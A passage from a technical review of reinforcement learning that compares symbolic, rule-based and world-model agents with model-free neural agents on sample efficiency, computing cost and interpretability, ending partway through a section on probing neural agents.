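*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) questions whether agents need full symbolic extraction. Its method, OCCAM, blanks out every pixel that doesn't belong to an object and passes the rest to an ordinary network. This masking was enough to reduce the network's reliance on misleading cues in Pong.

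Most of the rule-based agents below avoid the problem of perception by taking their objects from ready-made software, so their results show what rules can do when perception already works.

### Symbols in the policy: decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Trees are hard to train directly from reward, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, copied them from a trained neural agent. Their method, VIPER, works in rounds:

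1. Let the current tree play and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the neural agent plays instead.
2. Label each state with the action the neural agent would take there.
3. Draw a training sample from all the labelled states so far, favouring those where a mistake would cost the most.
4. Train a new tree on the sample, and at the end keep the best tree from all the rounds.

The weight of a state in step 3 is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst:

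w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

In the corridor, the weights are between 0.56 and 0.76, so all five cells matter about equally. If the right exit were a stairwell with a reward of −50, the weight of cell 5 would be 2.62 + 50 = 52.62, while cell 4 would stay at 0.56. VIPER would then draw cell 5 more than ninety times as often as cell 4, and the tree would get cell 5 right even if this caused errors in other cells.

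The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point. DAGGER, an earlier method that treats all mistakes alike, needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. The neural agent played from images, but the tree received numerical features that people had chosen to describe the position and motion of the ball and paddle.

Small trees are also easier to check. Bastani and colleagues built a toy version of Pong and used a logic solver to test whether a 31-node tree could ever lose. The solver found that the paddle may swing back and forth and miss a ball that starts near the edge. The neural agent didn't have this fault, so copying had introduced it. After they added one node to the tree, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Although the tree is model-free, the proof required a model of the game's dynamics, which people supplied. They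 had no such model for Atari Pong, so they couldn't do the same there.

A decision tree copied from a neural network can be large and still perform worse than the network. For a simulated running cheetah, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, against the network's 4,189. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that copied trees perform poorly when no tree can closely approximate the policy they copy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are not the best available trade-off between size and performance.

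### Symbols in the policy: weighted rules

NUDGE, which Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, uses logical rules that can apply to any object of the right type. In the game GetOut, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One of the rules is:

right(agent) ← type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), not has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)

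O1 and O2 are variables that stand for objects. The rule means "go right if you don't have the key and the key is to your right". At each step, NUDGE calculates the truth of every condition, combines them into a degree of truth for each rule, and turns the weighted results into a probability for each action.

NUDGE finds its rules using a trained neural agent. It starts from simple rules such as "jump if there is an enemy" and adds one condition at a time. It scores each candidate by how closely a policy made of that rule alone matches the neural agent's choices, and keeps the best. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights. People supply the concepts and the code that calculates them, and for the two Atari games in the study, an expert also supervised the rules.

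NUDGE's behavior depends as much on the weights of its rules as on their wording. In Loot, a game of matching keys to chests, it scored 5.66. With the same rules but every weight fixed at 1, it scored 0.51, about the same as random play. Someone who reads the rules without the weights could therefore badly misjudge what the agent will do.

Delfosse and colleagues also changed the games after training. In 3Fishes, the player eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones, but in the changed version whether a fish is safe depends on its colour. After they replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in the rules, NUDGE scored 3.26 against −0.37 for PPO. This shows that a person can repair a rule in seconds, but PPO received no equivalent help. The test with new chest colours in Loot is a fairer comparison, because nobody edited the rules and both agents received the same lists of objects. NUDGE scored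 5.63 and PPO 0.83.

### Symbols in the policy: a mix of rules and network

Rules are poor at fine timing, such as dodging a falling coconut. BlendRL, by Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), runs a rule-based policy and a neural policy side by side and mixes their action probabilities:

π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic

If β is 0.8, and the network gives "left" a probability of 0.9 while the rules give it 0.1, the agent goes left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In Kangaroo, readable rules also set β, giving more weight to the network when a monkey or a coconut is close and to the logic when nothing is nearby. PPO trains all the parts together, with an extra term that discourages the agent from switching either policy off.

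The scores below are human-normalised, with random play at 0 and a human reference at 1:

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 0.98 | 0.26 | 1.12 | 4.74 |
| Seaquest | 0.61 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.95 |
| Donkey Kong | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

A language model wrote BlendRL's rules, and the researchers deliberately didn't tell it that the player can punch monkeys, shoot enemies or jump over barrels. The network had to learn those skills from reward, so the high scores suggest that it can fill gaps in the rules. BlendRL's scores are harder to compare with those of PPO and DQN. None of the three agents has a world model, but BlendRL received lists of objects and prewritten rules, while PPO and DQN had only the screen. BlendRL also beat the neuro-symbolic SCoBots in all three games.

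### Symbols in the training signal

In some tasks, the right reward depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office. Arriving at the office should earn a reward of 1 if the robot has the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, although its location is the same in both cases.

A reward machine keeps track of the stage the task has reached. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of states, with arrows that depend on events and a reward for each arrow. Their coffee task looks like this, with each arrow marked "event / reward":

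```
                   coffee / 0                   office / 1
(u0: no coffee) -------------> (u1: has coffee) -------------> (end)
       |                               |
       | decoration / 0                | decoration / 0
       v                               v
     (end)                           (end)
```

The machine starts in u0. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u0, nothing happens, because u0 has no arrow for that event. Once the robot picks up the coffee, the machine moves to u1, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

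The agent's policy takes both the robot's location and the machine's state as input. The reward then no longer depends on hidden history, so standard methods such as Q-learning apply. The agent can also use the known stages to learn from less experience. The policy can be an ordinary neural network, in which case people can read the task but not how the agent performs it.

People supply the reward machine and a labelling function, which returns the events that occur at each step. Neither makes the agent model-based, because the machine contains no information about which way to walk to find coffee. Reward machines have limited memory because they have a finite number of states. They can represent "after the coffee" or "after the third visit", but can't keep an unlimited count of visits.

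### Symbols in the world model

The Concept-Grounded World Models of Andreoni and colleagues use symbols where DreamerV3 uses a latent state. Their main test environment, Two Rooms, is a 9-by-15 grid divided by a wall. The agent has to step on a button to open a door, go through it and reach a goal while avoiding lava. The six concepts are agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door.

An encoder network turns an image into a degree of truth for each concept in each cell, 810 numbers in all. It judges each cell only from that cell's own pixels. The predictor then calculates the next state from rules like this one:

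agent(1,2) and right and not wall(1,3) → next agent(1,3)

During training, "and" multiplies degrees of truth and "not" subtracts them from 1. If the encoder gives "agent in (1,2)" a truth of 0.9 and "wall in (1,3)" a truth of 0.2, moving right gives "agent in (1,3)" a truth of 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the next step. People write all the rules, so the predictor has nothing to learn.

The encoder has to learn what the concepts look like without anyone marking them in the images. In Two Rooms, each training trajectory comes with only three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

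L = L_spec + L_cons + L_pred + λL_H

- L_spec compares the labels with the truth of statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal", calculated from the encoded images.
- L_cons penalises broken constraints, such as "there is exactly one agent".
- L_pred compares the state that the rules predict with the state that the encoder reads from the next image.
- L_H keeps the degrees of truth away from 0 and 1 early in training, so that the encoder doesn't settle on a wrong answer too soon. Its weight λ falls to zero halfway through.

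An encoder can also satisfy the constraints without being useful. One constraint is that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there is a wall to its right. An encoder that never detects an agent satisfies this perfectly. Andreoni and colleagues therefore let such constraints change only the conclusion, here the wall, and not the evidence for it. They measured recognition in Two Rooms with the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms. It fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.25 without this safeguard, and to 0.63 without L_H.

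To plan, the agent encodes the first image and then works entirely with the rules. A plan is a table of degrees of truth, one for each action at each step. The agent runs it through the rules and calculates the truth of the goal statement, "the agent eventually reaches the goal". It then changes the table by gradient ascent to make that statement truer:

A* = argmax v(goal, Z(A))

Here A is the plan, Z(A) is the sequence of states it produces, and v is the degree of truth. If the goal is two cells to the left and the plan gives "left" a truth of 0.6 at both steps, the goal has a truth of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Raising either 0.6 raises the goal's truth. The agent improves 128 plans in parallel, with random noise to help them escape dead ends, and carries out the best one.

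Multiplication worked better for learning than a logic in which "and" takes the minimum and "or" the maximum. The minimum passes a gradient to only one of its inputs, and encoders trained with this logic failed to learn the concepts at any training set size. With added noise, however, planning with this logic produced more successful plans than planning with multiplication.

### How much better is the symbolic world model?

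Andreoni and colleagues compared their agent with LeWorldModel, a neural world model that predicts its own next latent state. They gave the neural model several advantages, including a reward at every frame, four times as many training updates and a new observation of the environment every five actions.

Both models recognised the concepts in a current image almost perfectly, although the neural one needed a probe, a simple classifier trained on the true concepts, to read them out. The difference appeared when the models predicted ahead. The table gives F1 scores for the agent and the door in Two Rooms after 40 predicted steps:

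| Training trajectories | Concept-Grounded World Model | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Small errors in the learned dynamics build up over 40 steps, whereas correct rules applied to a correctly encoded state keep giving correct predictions. But supplying rules was not enough. NeSy-MM, an earlier neuro-symbolic model, received the same rules and labels but reached an F1 of only 0.78 across all concepts with 3,200 trajectories.

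The planning results are just as one-sided. In Ice Slider, a puzzle in which the agent slides until something stops it, the symbolic agent solved 100% of the test cases and the neural agent 69.1%. When the plan could be no longer than the shortest solution, the symbolic agent still solved 100%, but the neural agent solved only 3.6%. In the full version of Two Rooms, the symbolic agent solved 96.3%. Andreoni and colleagues then changed the door so that pressing the button made it open and close at every step and crush anyone standing in it. The symbolic agent solved 94.9% of these cases and the neural agent 7.2%.

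The symbolic agent received complete rules for a deterministic, fully observable world, while the neural agent had to learn the dynamics from examples. The comparison therefore measures the value of correct rules more than the value of symbols. The planning tests used only models trained on 3,200 trajectories, so the results for 50 trajectories apply only to recognition.

The door test is the most uneven comparison. Andreoni and colleagues replaced the symbolic agent's rules with ones that described the new door, but gave the neural agent neither a description nor further training. The 94.9% result shows that people can edit this world model without retraining its encoder, which is an advantage when they know what has changed. It doesn't show that the agent can notice or work out a change by itself. With the old rules, the agent would have planned for a door that stays open.

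A test with three times as much lava was fairer, because the rules stayed the same and neither agent received new information. The symbolic agent solved 88.4% of those cases, while the neural agent rarely reached the goal.

### Who has to write the concepts?

The most common objection to these agents is that they require human work. People must choose the concepts, write code to detect them and, in a Concept-Grounded World Model, describe how the whole world works. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if people give it enough concepts. The usual reply is that pretrained language and vision models can now do this work. Researchers have tried this for each of the four uses of symbols, with partial success.

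BlendRL used GPT-4o to write the rules in its policy, the concepts and the code that calculates them. GPT-4o was given a description of the game and its objects, and an example set of rules from NUDGE. However, the later GRAIL paper, which shares several authors with BlendRL, describes BlendRL's concept definitions as hand-crafted, so the language model may not have removed much of the manual work.

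GRAIL takes a rough definition of a concept from a language model and adjusts it through play. A term in the PPO objective keeps the learned meaning close to the rough one. If that term is too strong, the concept stays too generic to be useful, and if it is too weak, the concept can lose its meaning. In Kangaroo, "left of" came to apply along horizontal bands at the height of each platform, and in Skiing, to a diagonal area above each flag, where a skier has to start turning. GRAIL matched or beat agents with hand-made concepts in simplified versions of three Atari games. In the full games, earning more reward sometimes conflicted with completing the intended goal.

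In *ARM-FM* (2025), a pretrained model writes the reward machine from a description of the task, but the labelling function depends on the environment's source code. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns the labelling function from recorded behaviour, but this requires manual labels. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) automates both parts, using a language model to write the machine and a vision-language model to label the images.

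Image labels are sometimes wrong, so Parac and colleagues' agent keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. Suppose coffee is present in 5% of images, and the vision model reports it in 90% of those and in 10% of the others. One report of coffee then means only a 32% chance that coffee is present. RM-VLM succeeded more often than other methods based on vision-language models in navigation, robot handling and object collection. But Parac and colleagues estimated the error rates by comparing the model's labels with correct ones, so someone still has to provide correct labels.

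Language models can also propose the rules of a world model. In *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggested the conditions and effects of each action and revised them based on what happened. This worked in two-dimensional games, including a multiplayer cooking game. The method needed no expert definitions of the actions, which addresses the largest requirement of Concept-Grounded World Models, though in a different system.

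Recognising the current state remains a weak point. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and Feng, 2026), a vision-language model explored a simulated home and recorded facts for a symbolic planner. The agents completed more than 90% of tasks in two household simulators. Most of the remaining failures came from wrong or missing facts about the home rather than from planning.

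## How much experience and computing does each kind need?

Researchers add rules or a world model to an agent partly because they hope it will learn from less experience. Rules require human work, and a world model requires computing. For small problems with a finite list of states, proofs have largely settled when adding them is worthwhile. For video games and simulated robots, researchers have only measurements, and the ranking of agents changes with the task, the amount of play and the amount of computing.

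### Problems small enough for a table

Suppose the floor of the corridor is slippery, so the same step from the same cell sometimes fails. The agent then has to try each action many times to learn how likely each outcome is. Sample complexity is the number of steps the agent needs to get its answer within a given error.

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, studied an agent that can try any action in any state at will, as in a simulator. Their model-based method tries every combination of state and action equally often and records how often each next state follows. It then sweeps through the states using these estimated probabilities, as in the corridor. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of its action values are within ε of the correct ones after a number of samples of the order of

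N log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

where N is the number of combinations. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about a thousand times as many, because rewards much further away then matter. Azar and colleagues also proved that on some problems every algorithm needs this many samples, apart from a constant factor. In this setting, a model-free agent can at best match the model-based one.

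Most agents can't jump to any state they like. They have to walk there, and they lose reward while they explore. Regret measures this loss as the total reward an agent misses by not acting optimally from the start. For a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, theorists have shown that no algorithm can guarantee a regret after T steps below the order of √(H²SAT). Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods that reach this limit, ignoring logarithmic factors:

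| Method | Learns a world model | Steps before the guarantee holds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI | Yes | S³AH⁶ | S²AH |
| UCB-Q-Advantage | No | S⁶A⁴H²⁸ | SAH |
| UCB-M-Q | No | SAH⁶ | S²AH |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | No | SAH¹⁰ | SAH |

Both families reach the same limit, so with a finite table neither inherently needs less experience. The step counts are useful only for comparing how the methods scale, because for episodes of H = 100 steps, H¹⁰ alone is 10²⁰, far more steps than any agent will take.

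The difference in memory is more practical. In a slippery corridor of five cells, a full world model needs a probability for each possible next cell after each of the ten combinations of cell and action, or 50 numbers. A model-free agent needs only ten values. With 10,000 cells, the world model needs 200 million numbers and the model-free agent 20,000. Some theorists define a model-free algorithm as one whose memory grows more slowly than S²AH. By that definition, UCB-M-Q isn't model-free, although it never estimates where an action leads.

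### When a world model can save exponentially many trials

A table becomes too large to use when the state combines many variables. Twenty variables with four possible values each give about a trillion states. If the next value of each variable depends only on the action, the time and one other variable, 12,800 probabilities describe all the transitions of a 20-step episode with two actions. Problems with this structure are called factored.

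Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, proved that a world model can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs in such problems. Their proof required a definition of "model-free" that also covers algorithms nobody has invented yet. They give the agent a set G of candidate functions, such as all the value functions it might learn. The agent counts as model-free if it can learn about an observation x only through the numbers g(x, a), for every function g in G and every action a. When the functions are stored as tables, these numbers are enough to identify the state, so the agent loses no information. In larger problems, two different observations can produce identical numbers, and the agent then can't tell them apart.

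The theorem concerns a family of factored problems with episodes of H steps and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. The number of episodes a model-based algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows only as a power of H. Any model-free algorithm that uses far fewer than 2ᴴ episodes has, on at least one of these problems, at least a one-in-three chance of returning a policy that earns more than 0.5 less than the best policy. For episodes of 30 steps, 2ᴴ is about a billion.

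The two algorithms start with different knowledge, however. The model-based one has a set of candidate models that includes the true one, while the model-free one has a set of functions that includes the optimal action values. The model-based assumption is stronger, because the true model determines the optimal values, but different environments can have the same optimal values. In factored problems, theorists usually also assume that the learner knows the reward and which variables influence which.

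The theorem's bound also depends on G, which contains only the optimal values and policies of the candidate models. Sun and colleagues show that a richer set of functions can reveal the hidden state, in which case the bound no longer applies. A network like DQN's can represent far more functions than the optimal ones, so the theorem doesn't establish that DQN needs exponentially many games. The bound also covers only the number of episodes, not computing time. Finding the best plan in a known factored model is NP-hard, so it can be extremely slow.

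The gap is smaller in linear control, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. Sun and colleagues cite work by Tu and Recht in which the experience needed grew more slowly with the number of dimensions for the best model-based methods than for the model-free methods of the time.

### A simple world with a complicated value function

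Another argument for world models concerns what a network has to represent. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example that amounts to a row of n lamps. With each action, the agent picks two lamps and flips both switches, and it earns a reward when all the lamps are off.

This world is easy to predict, because the next state is the current one with two lamps switched. Its values are harder to represent. The agent can always reach the reward from a state with an even number of lit lamps, but an odd number stays odd, so the agent can never turn them all off and the value is 0. The value therefore depends on whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even, which changes whenever any single lamp changes. A logic circuit with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many gates to compute this as n grows,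 but only a modest number to predict the next state.

Zhu and colleagues extended the result to a broad class of problems in which nearly every case has a simple model and complicated values. They also trained networks on data from several simulated robots, and the errors were smaller for the transitions and rewards than for the optimal action values.

A deeper network might avoid this difficulty, because a small circuit can tell odd from even if its number of layers can grow with n. The proof is also about how hard a function is to represent, not how many steps an agent needs to learn it. Zhu and colleagues argue that the two are related, because a more complicated function usually requires a larger set of candidate functions and therefore more data.

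### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of learning from little experience is Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so this is about two hours of play per game. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) explain in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory.

Scores are human-normalised:

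(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Results vary widely between games. In the runs by Feigenbaum and colleagues, a model-free agent called BBF scored 341.6 in Breakout, where random play gets 0.9 and the human reference is 30, giving a normalised score of 11.7. In Private Eye, BBF scored 33 against a human reference of 69,571, giving a normalised score of about 0.0001. Breakout alone adds 0.45 to the mean normalised score over 26 games, which is why researchers prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores.

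The table below combines results that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* with those of EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which gives a mean and a median:

| Agent | World model | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' agent | No | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 |
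| BBF | No | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| DIAMOND | Yes | 1.459 | 0.373 | 0.641 |
| STORM | Yes | 1.266 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| IRIS | Yes | 1.046 | 0.289 | 0.501 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 1.120 | 0.466 | 0.490 |
| EfficientZero | Yes | 1.904 | 1.160 | – |

BBF's IQM is more than twice DreamerV3's. Like Rainbow outperforming SimPLe, this is evidence against the idea that learning from little experience requires a world model. EfficientZero has a world model and a higher median than BBF, though, so these results don't show that world models are a handicap. EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human reference in both mean and median after two hours of play. DQN had reached a similar mean, 2.20, and a median of 0.959 on these games, but with 500 times as much data. A later version of EfficientZero, described in *EfficientZero V2* (2024), did better still on Atari 100k with fewer simulations per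 search.

BBF is a descendant of DQN with a much larger network, but its results also depend on how it trains. It trains many times on each stored step, periodically resets part of its network and applies weight decay, which keeps the weights small. It also uses SPR's prediction task, so its network learns partly from prediction even though BBF is model-free.

Liu and colleagues measured how much prediction tasks help NASDAQ, their model-free agent. Without them, its interquartile mean score on Atari 100k was 0.23. Learning to predict the next frame raised the score to 0.36, and also learning to predict the reward over the next few steps raised it to 0.42. In the same study, DreamerV3 scored 0.54, higher than NASDAQ and three other model-free agents, including SPR, but its network was about 40 times as large as NASDAQ's.

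DreamerV3 scores below BBF but above smaller model-free agents. Network size can't fully explain this ranking, since DreamerV3 has about 200 million parameters and BBF has about 39 million. DreamerV3's score also differs by 0.05 between the two studies, twice the gap between BBF and Chen and colleagues' agent, so small differences on this benchmark are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

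### More play and other tasks

DreamerV3 looks better with more training data. Acharjee and Ravindran compared agents on 43 Atari games after 10 million frames, 25 times as many as in Atari 100k. In their summary table, DreamerV3 has a relative score of 1.00, their own model-free agent 0.94 and PPO 0.82. This evidence is weak because they ran PPO with default settings and because one passage contradicts the table, listing DreamerV3 among the agents that theirs outperformed on Atari.

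Harder games don't necessarily favour a world model either. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested a model-free agent called Wayfarer on ten games that require long exploration or delay rewards. Wayfarer learns skills that take many steps, such as crossing a room, and can choose a skill as if it were a single action. It achieved the best results so far among agents that learn from a single stream of experience. The largest gains came in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. BBF had scored close to zero in Private Eye in the two-hour test, and Montezuma's Revenge isn't one of the 26 games in Atari 100k.

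In simulated robot control, the order changes again. The table gives IQM scores from Liu and colleagues, with a maximum of 1,000 for the robot tasks:

| Agent | World model | Robots, sensor readings | Robots, camera images | Atari 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | No | 898 | 701 | 0.42 |
| MR.Q | No | 886 | 686 | 0.41 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 868 | 501 | – |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 577 | 452 | 0.54 |

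DreamerV3 leads on Atari and comes last on both sets of robot tasks. Acharjee and Ravindran found the same pattern and noted that DreamerV3 struggled most with simulated dogs and humanoids. But TD-MPC2, another world-model agent, nearly matches the model-free agents when it receives sensor readings, and *EfficientZero V2* describes a world-model agent that beat DreamerV3 by 45 per cent on control from images. DreamerV3's poor results on robot tasks are therefore evidence against using DreamerV3 for these tasks more than against world models in general.

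One possible cause is model error. An agent that trains on predicted steps, as in Dyna, also learns from the mistakes in them. An inaccurate dynamics model can make these predicted steps less useful for training, according to Feigenbaum and colleagues, who cite Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's 2025 study of the limits of Dyna-style training.

### Trading computing for experience

The replay ratio is the number of training updates per real step. DQN's is 0.25, or one update every four steps, so it would make 25,000 updates in the 100,000 steps of Atari 100k. BBF performs best at a ratio of 8, or 800,000 updates in the same number of steps. Much of the progress in learning from little experience has come from doing more updates per real step, without a world model.

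Reusing data more heavily can eventually let a few weights dominate their layers, which can make it harder for the network to learn anything new. Chen and colleagues compared the largest weight in each layer with the weight at the 99th percentile. This ratio grew during training, and it grew faster at a replay ratio of 4 than at 1 or 2. Their agent resets a layer when its weight ratio gets too high.

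They also found a feedback loop in the values. When an agent replays a rewarded step, it raises the value of that action in the current state. The next state usually looks similar, so the network raises the value of the same action there too. This raises the update's target, and the cycle repeats. In the extreme case, the value approaches r / (1 − γ), so a single reward r of 1 could produce a value of 100 at a discount γ of 0.99. Chen and colleagues break the loop by excluding the same action from the target after a rewarded step.

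Another way to spend computing is on more networks. MeanQ-BBF, the agent that Feigenbaum and colleagues built, trains five copies of BBF and averages their value estimates, which cancels some of the random error. They compared it with ordinary BBF and with a single BBF network enlarged to a similar total size:

| Agent | Parameters | IQM | GPU-hours relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
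| MeanQ-BBF, five members | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 |
| One enlarged BBF | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 |

The enlarged network used the most computing. It also performed worst, probably because it overfitted the small amount of data. The ensemble uses more than five times as much computing as BBF because each of its five members computes its targets using value estimates from all five, which takes 25 evaluations instead of one.

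The gain was modest and uneven. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games, but scored less than half as much as BBF in Kangaroo. To save computing, Feigenbaum and colleagues ran every agent at a replay ratio of 2, so BBF's 0.84 isn't directly comparable with the 1.045 in the earlier table. They expect a higher ratio to help the ensemble too, but they didn't test whether BBF would gain more from using the extra GPU-hours for a higher replay ratio.

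World models require extra computation, and its timing depends on how the agent uses the model. DreamerV3 does most of it during training, whereas MuZero and TD-MPC2 also plan with the model at every decision. At 50 simulations per move, a MuZero agent would run 5 million simulations just to choose its actions in one game of Atari 100k, and it would still have to search before each move after training. Planning at every decision can be too slow for a robot that has to react within milliseconds.

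Training times from different papers are hard to compare because the hardware and network sizes differ. Liu and colleagues ran several agents on the same graphics card, an RTX 4090, and shrank DreamerV3 to about the size of the others. On a running-cheetah task, NASDAQ trained much faster than both DreamerV3 and MR.Q. With camera images, it also trained faster than DrQ-v2, a simpler model-free agent, because NASDAQ reuses its image encoder's output for several purposes.

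Whether it is worth using more computing to save real steps depends on how much time each step takes and how much wear it causes. In a fast simulator, a simple agent that needs ten times as many steps may finish sooner. On a physical robot, days of extra computing can be worthwhile.

### Rules that save experience

Rules can also reduce the experience an agent needs, even if they cover only part of the task. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) used rules to guide a DQN agent in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must find a key, open a door of the same colour and reach a goal. One rule recommends picking up a key if it matches the door and the agent isn't carrying anything. The rules came from earlier research on a 5-by-5 grid with one key.

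The rules affect the agent's choices in two ways. When it explores, it favours the recommended actions instead of choosing uniformly. With five actions, one recommendation and a confidence ρ of 0.8, the recommended action has a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.125. When the agent relies on its learned values, it multiplies each value by

1 + εw

where ε is the current exploration rate and w is ρ for recommended actions and 1 − ρ for the rest. At an ε of 0.3, the factors are 1.24 and 1.06. A recommended action therefore wins if its learned value is at least about 85 per cent of the best alternative. As ε falls during training, the rules lose influence.

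On an 8-by-8 grid with one key, the guided agent did about as well as plain DQN. With two or four keys, its return was more than twice DQN's. But on a 16-by-16 grid with four keys, all the agents did poorly. Checking the rules added only 1.3 to 5 per cent to the running time, for example eight minutes to a run of 2 hours and 46 minutes.

The rules were imperfect because they came from a simpler version of the task. Veronese and colleagues varied ρ, the agent's confidence in the rules. Performance suffered when ρ was 0.5 or less, because the agent made too little use of the rules, and when ρ was close to 1, because it repeated their mistakes.

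*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) applies the same idea to PPO in two ways. H-PPO-Product multiplies the probability of each recommended action by up to 2, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If five actions each start at 0.2, a single recommended action can rise to one third. H-PPO-SymLoss instead adds a term to the training objective that pulls the policy towards the rules. Both effects fade during training.

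H-PPO-Product was better at finding rewards. It was the only agent to get close to the best possible return on the 16-by-16 grid with four keys. In an office world where the agent had to deliver coffee and mail, the rules covered only the coffee. There, H-PPO-Product learned fastest at first but levelled off, while H-PPO-SymLoss started slowly and ended with the highest return.

Partial rules can also hurt performance. In WaterWorld, the agent has to touch moving balls in a given order of colours. The rules covered the sequence from red to green, but a harder version also required blue and then cyan. H-PPO-Product still did best, but H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than PPO with no rules. Murari and colleagues suggest that the extra term in H-PPO-SymLoss restricted exploration too much early in training.

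How the agent receives the knowledge matters too. Murari and colleagues also turned the rules into a reward machine that gave PPO extra rewards for following them. On the 8-by-8 grid with four keys, this agent's return stayed at zero throughout training, below plain PPO's.

In both studies, the guided and plain agents all lacked a world model, so comparing them does test the effect of symbolic knowledge. But the comparisons may overstate that effect, because the researchers tuned the neural baselines on the easiest tasks and kept most of those settings for the harder ones. The step counts also leave out the experience that produced the rules, and people supplied the code that recognises keys, doors and colours.

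The savings are also relative to a large training budget. For the 16-by-16 grid with four keys, it was 100 million steps, a thousand times as many as an agent gets for a game in Atari 100k. The guided agents learned faster because their rules contained information that plain DQN and PPO had to discover by trial and error. Writing an agent's policy in symbols doesn't by itself reduce the number of steps. Concept-Grounded World Models rely most on supplied information, since people write all their rules, and they needed only 50 training trajectories to learn to recognise their concepts.

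## What can be learned by looking inside a neural agent?

A symbolic agent's rules use concepts that people chose, but a neural agent stores what it has learned in thousands or millions of unlabelled weights, so researchers have to study it after training. Glanois and colleagues call this kind of study explainability and reserve "interpretability" for models that people can follow directly. By their definition, a network can be more interpretable than a decision tree, since a person can work through a network with a few hidden nodes but not an extremely deep tree.

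### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One method blurs each small patch of the screen in turn and measures how much the output changes. Other methods hide whole objects or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Researchers often treat the highlighted regions as the agent's focus and infer a strategy from them.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested such inferences in versions of two Atari games that let them move objects and edit the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top layers. One map of a trained agent strongly highlighted this tunnel, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But the highlighting weakened when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the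 left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, so it is poor evidence for a general strategy of aiming at tunnels.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues then froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse to varying degrees, often because it died early, but the maps barely changed. They correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but showed almost nothing about how.

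Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps. Forty tried to explain the behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One problem is that blurring a patch creates an image the game would never show, so the network's response may not reflect normal play. Another is that a concept like "aiming" comes from the person looking at the map. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game.

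### Probes and interventions

A probe looks for a specific fact in a network's internal activity. For each possible answer k, a linear probe calculates

score(k) = w_k · g

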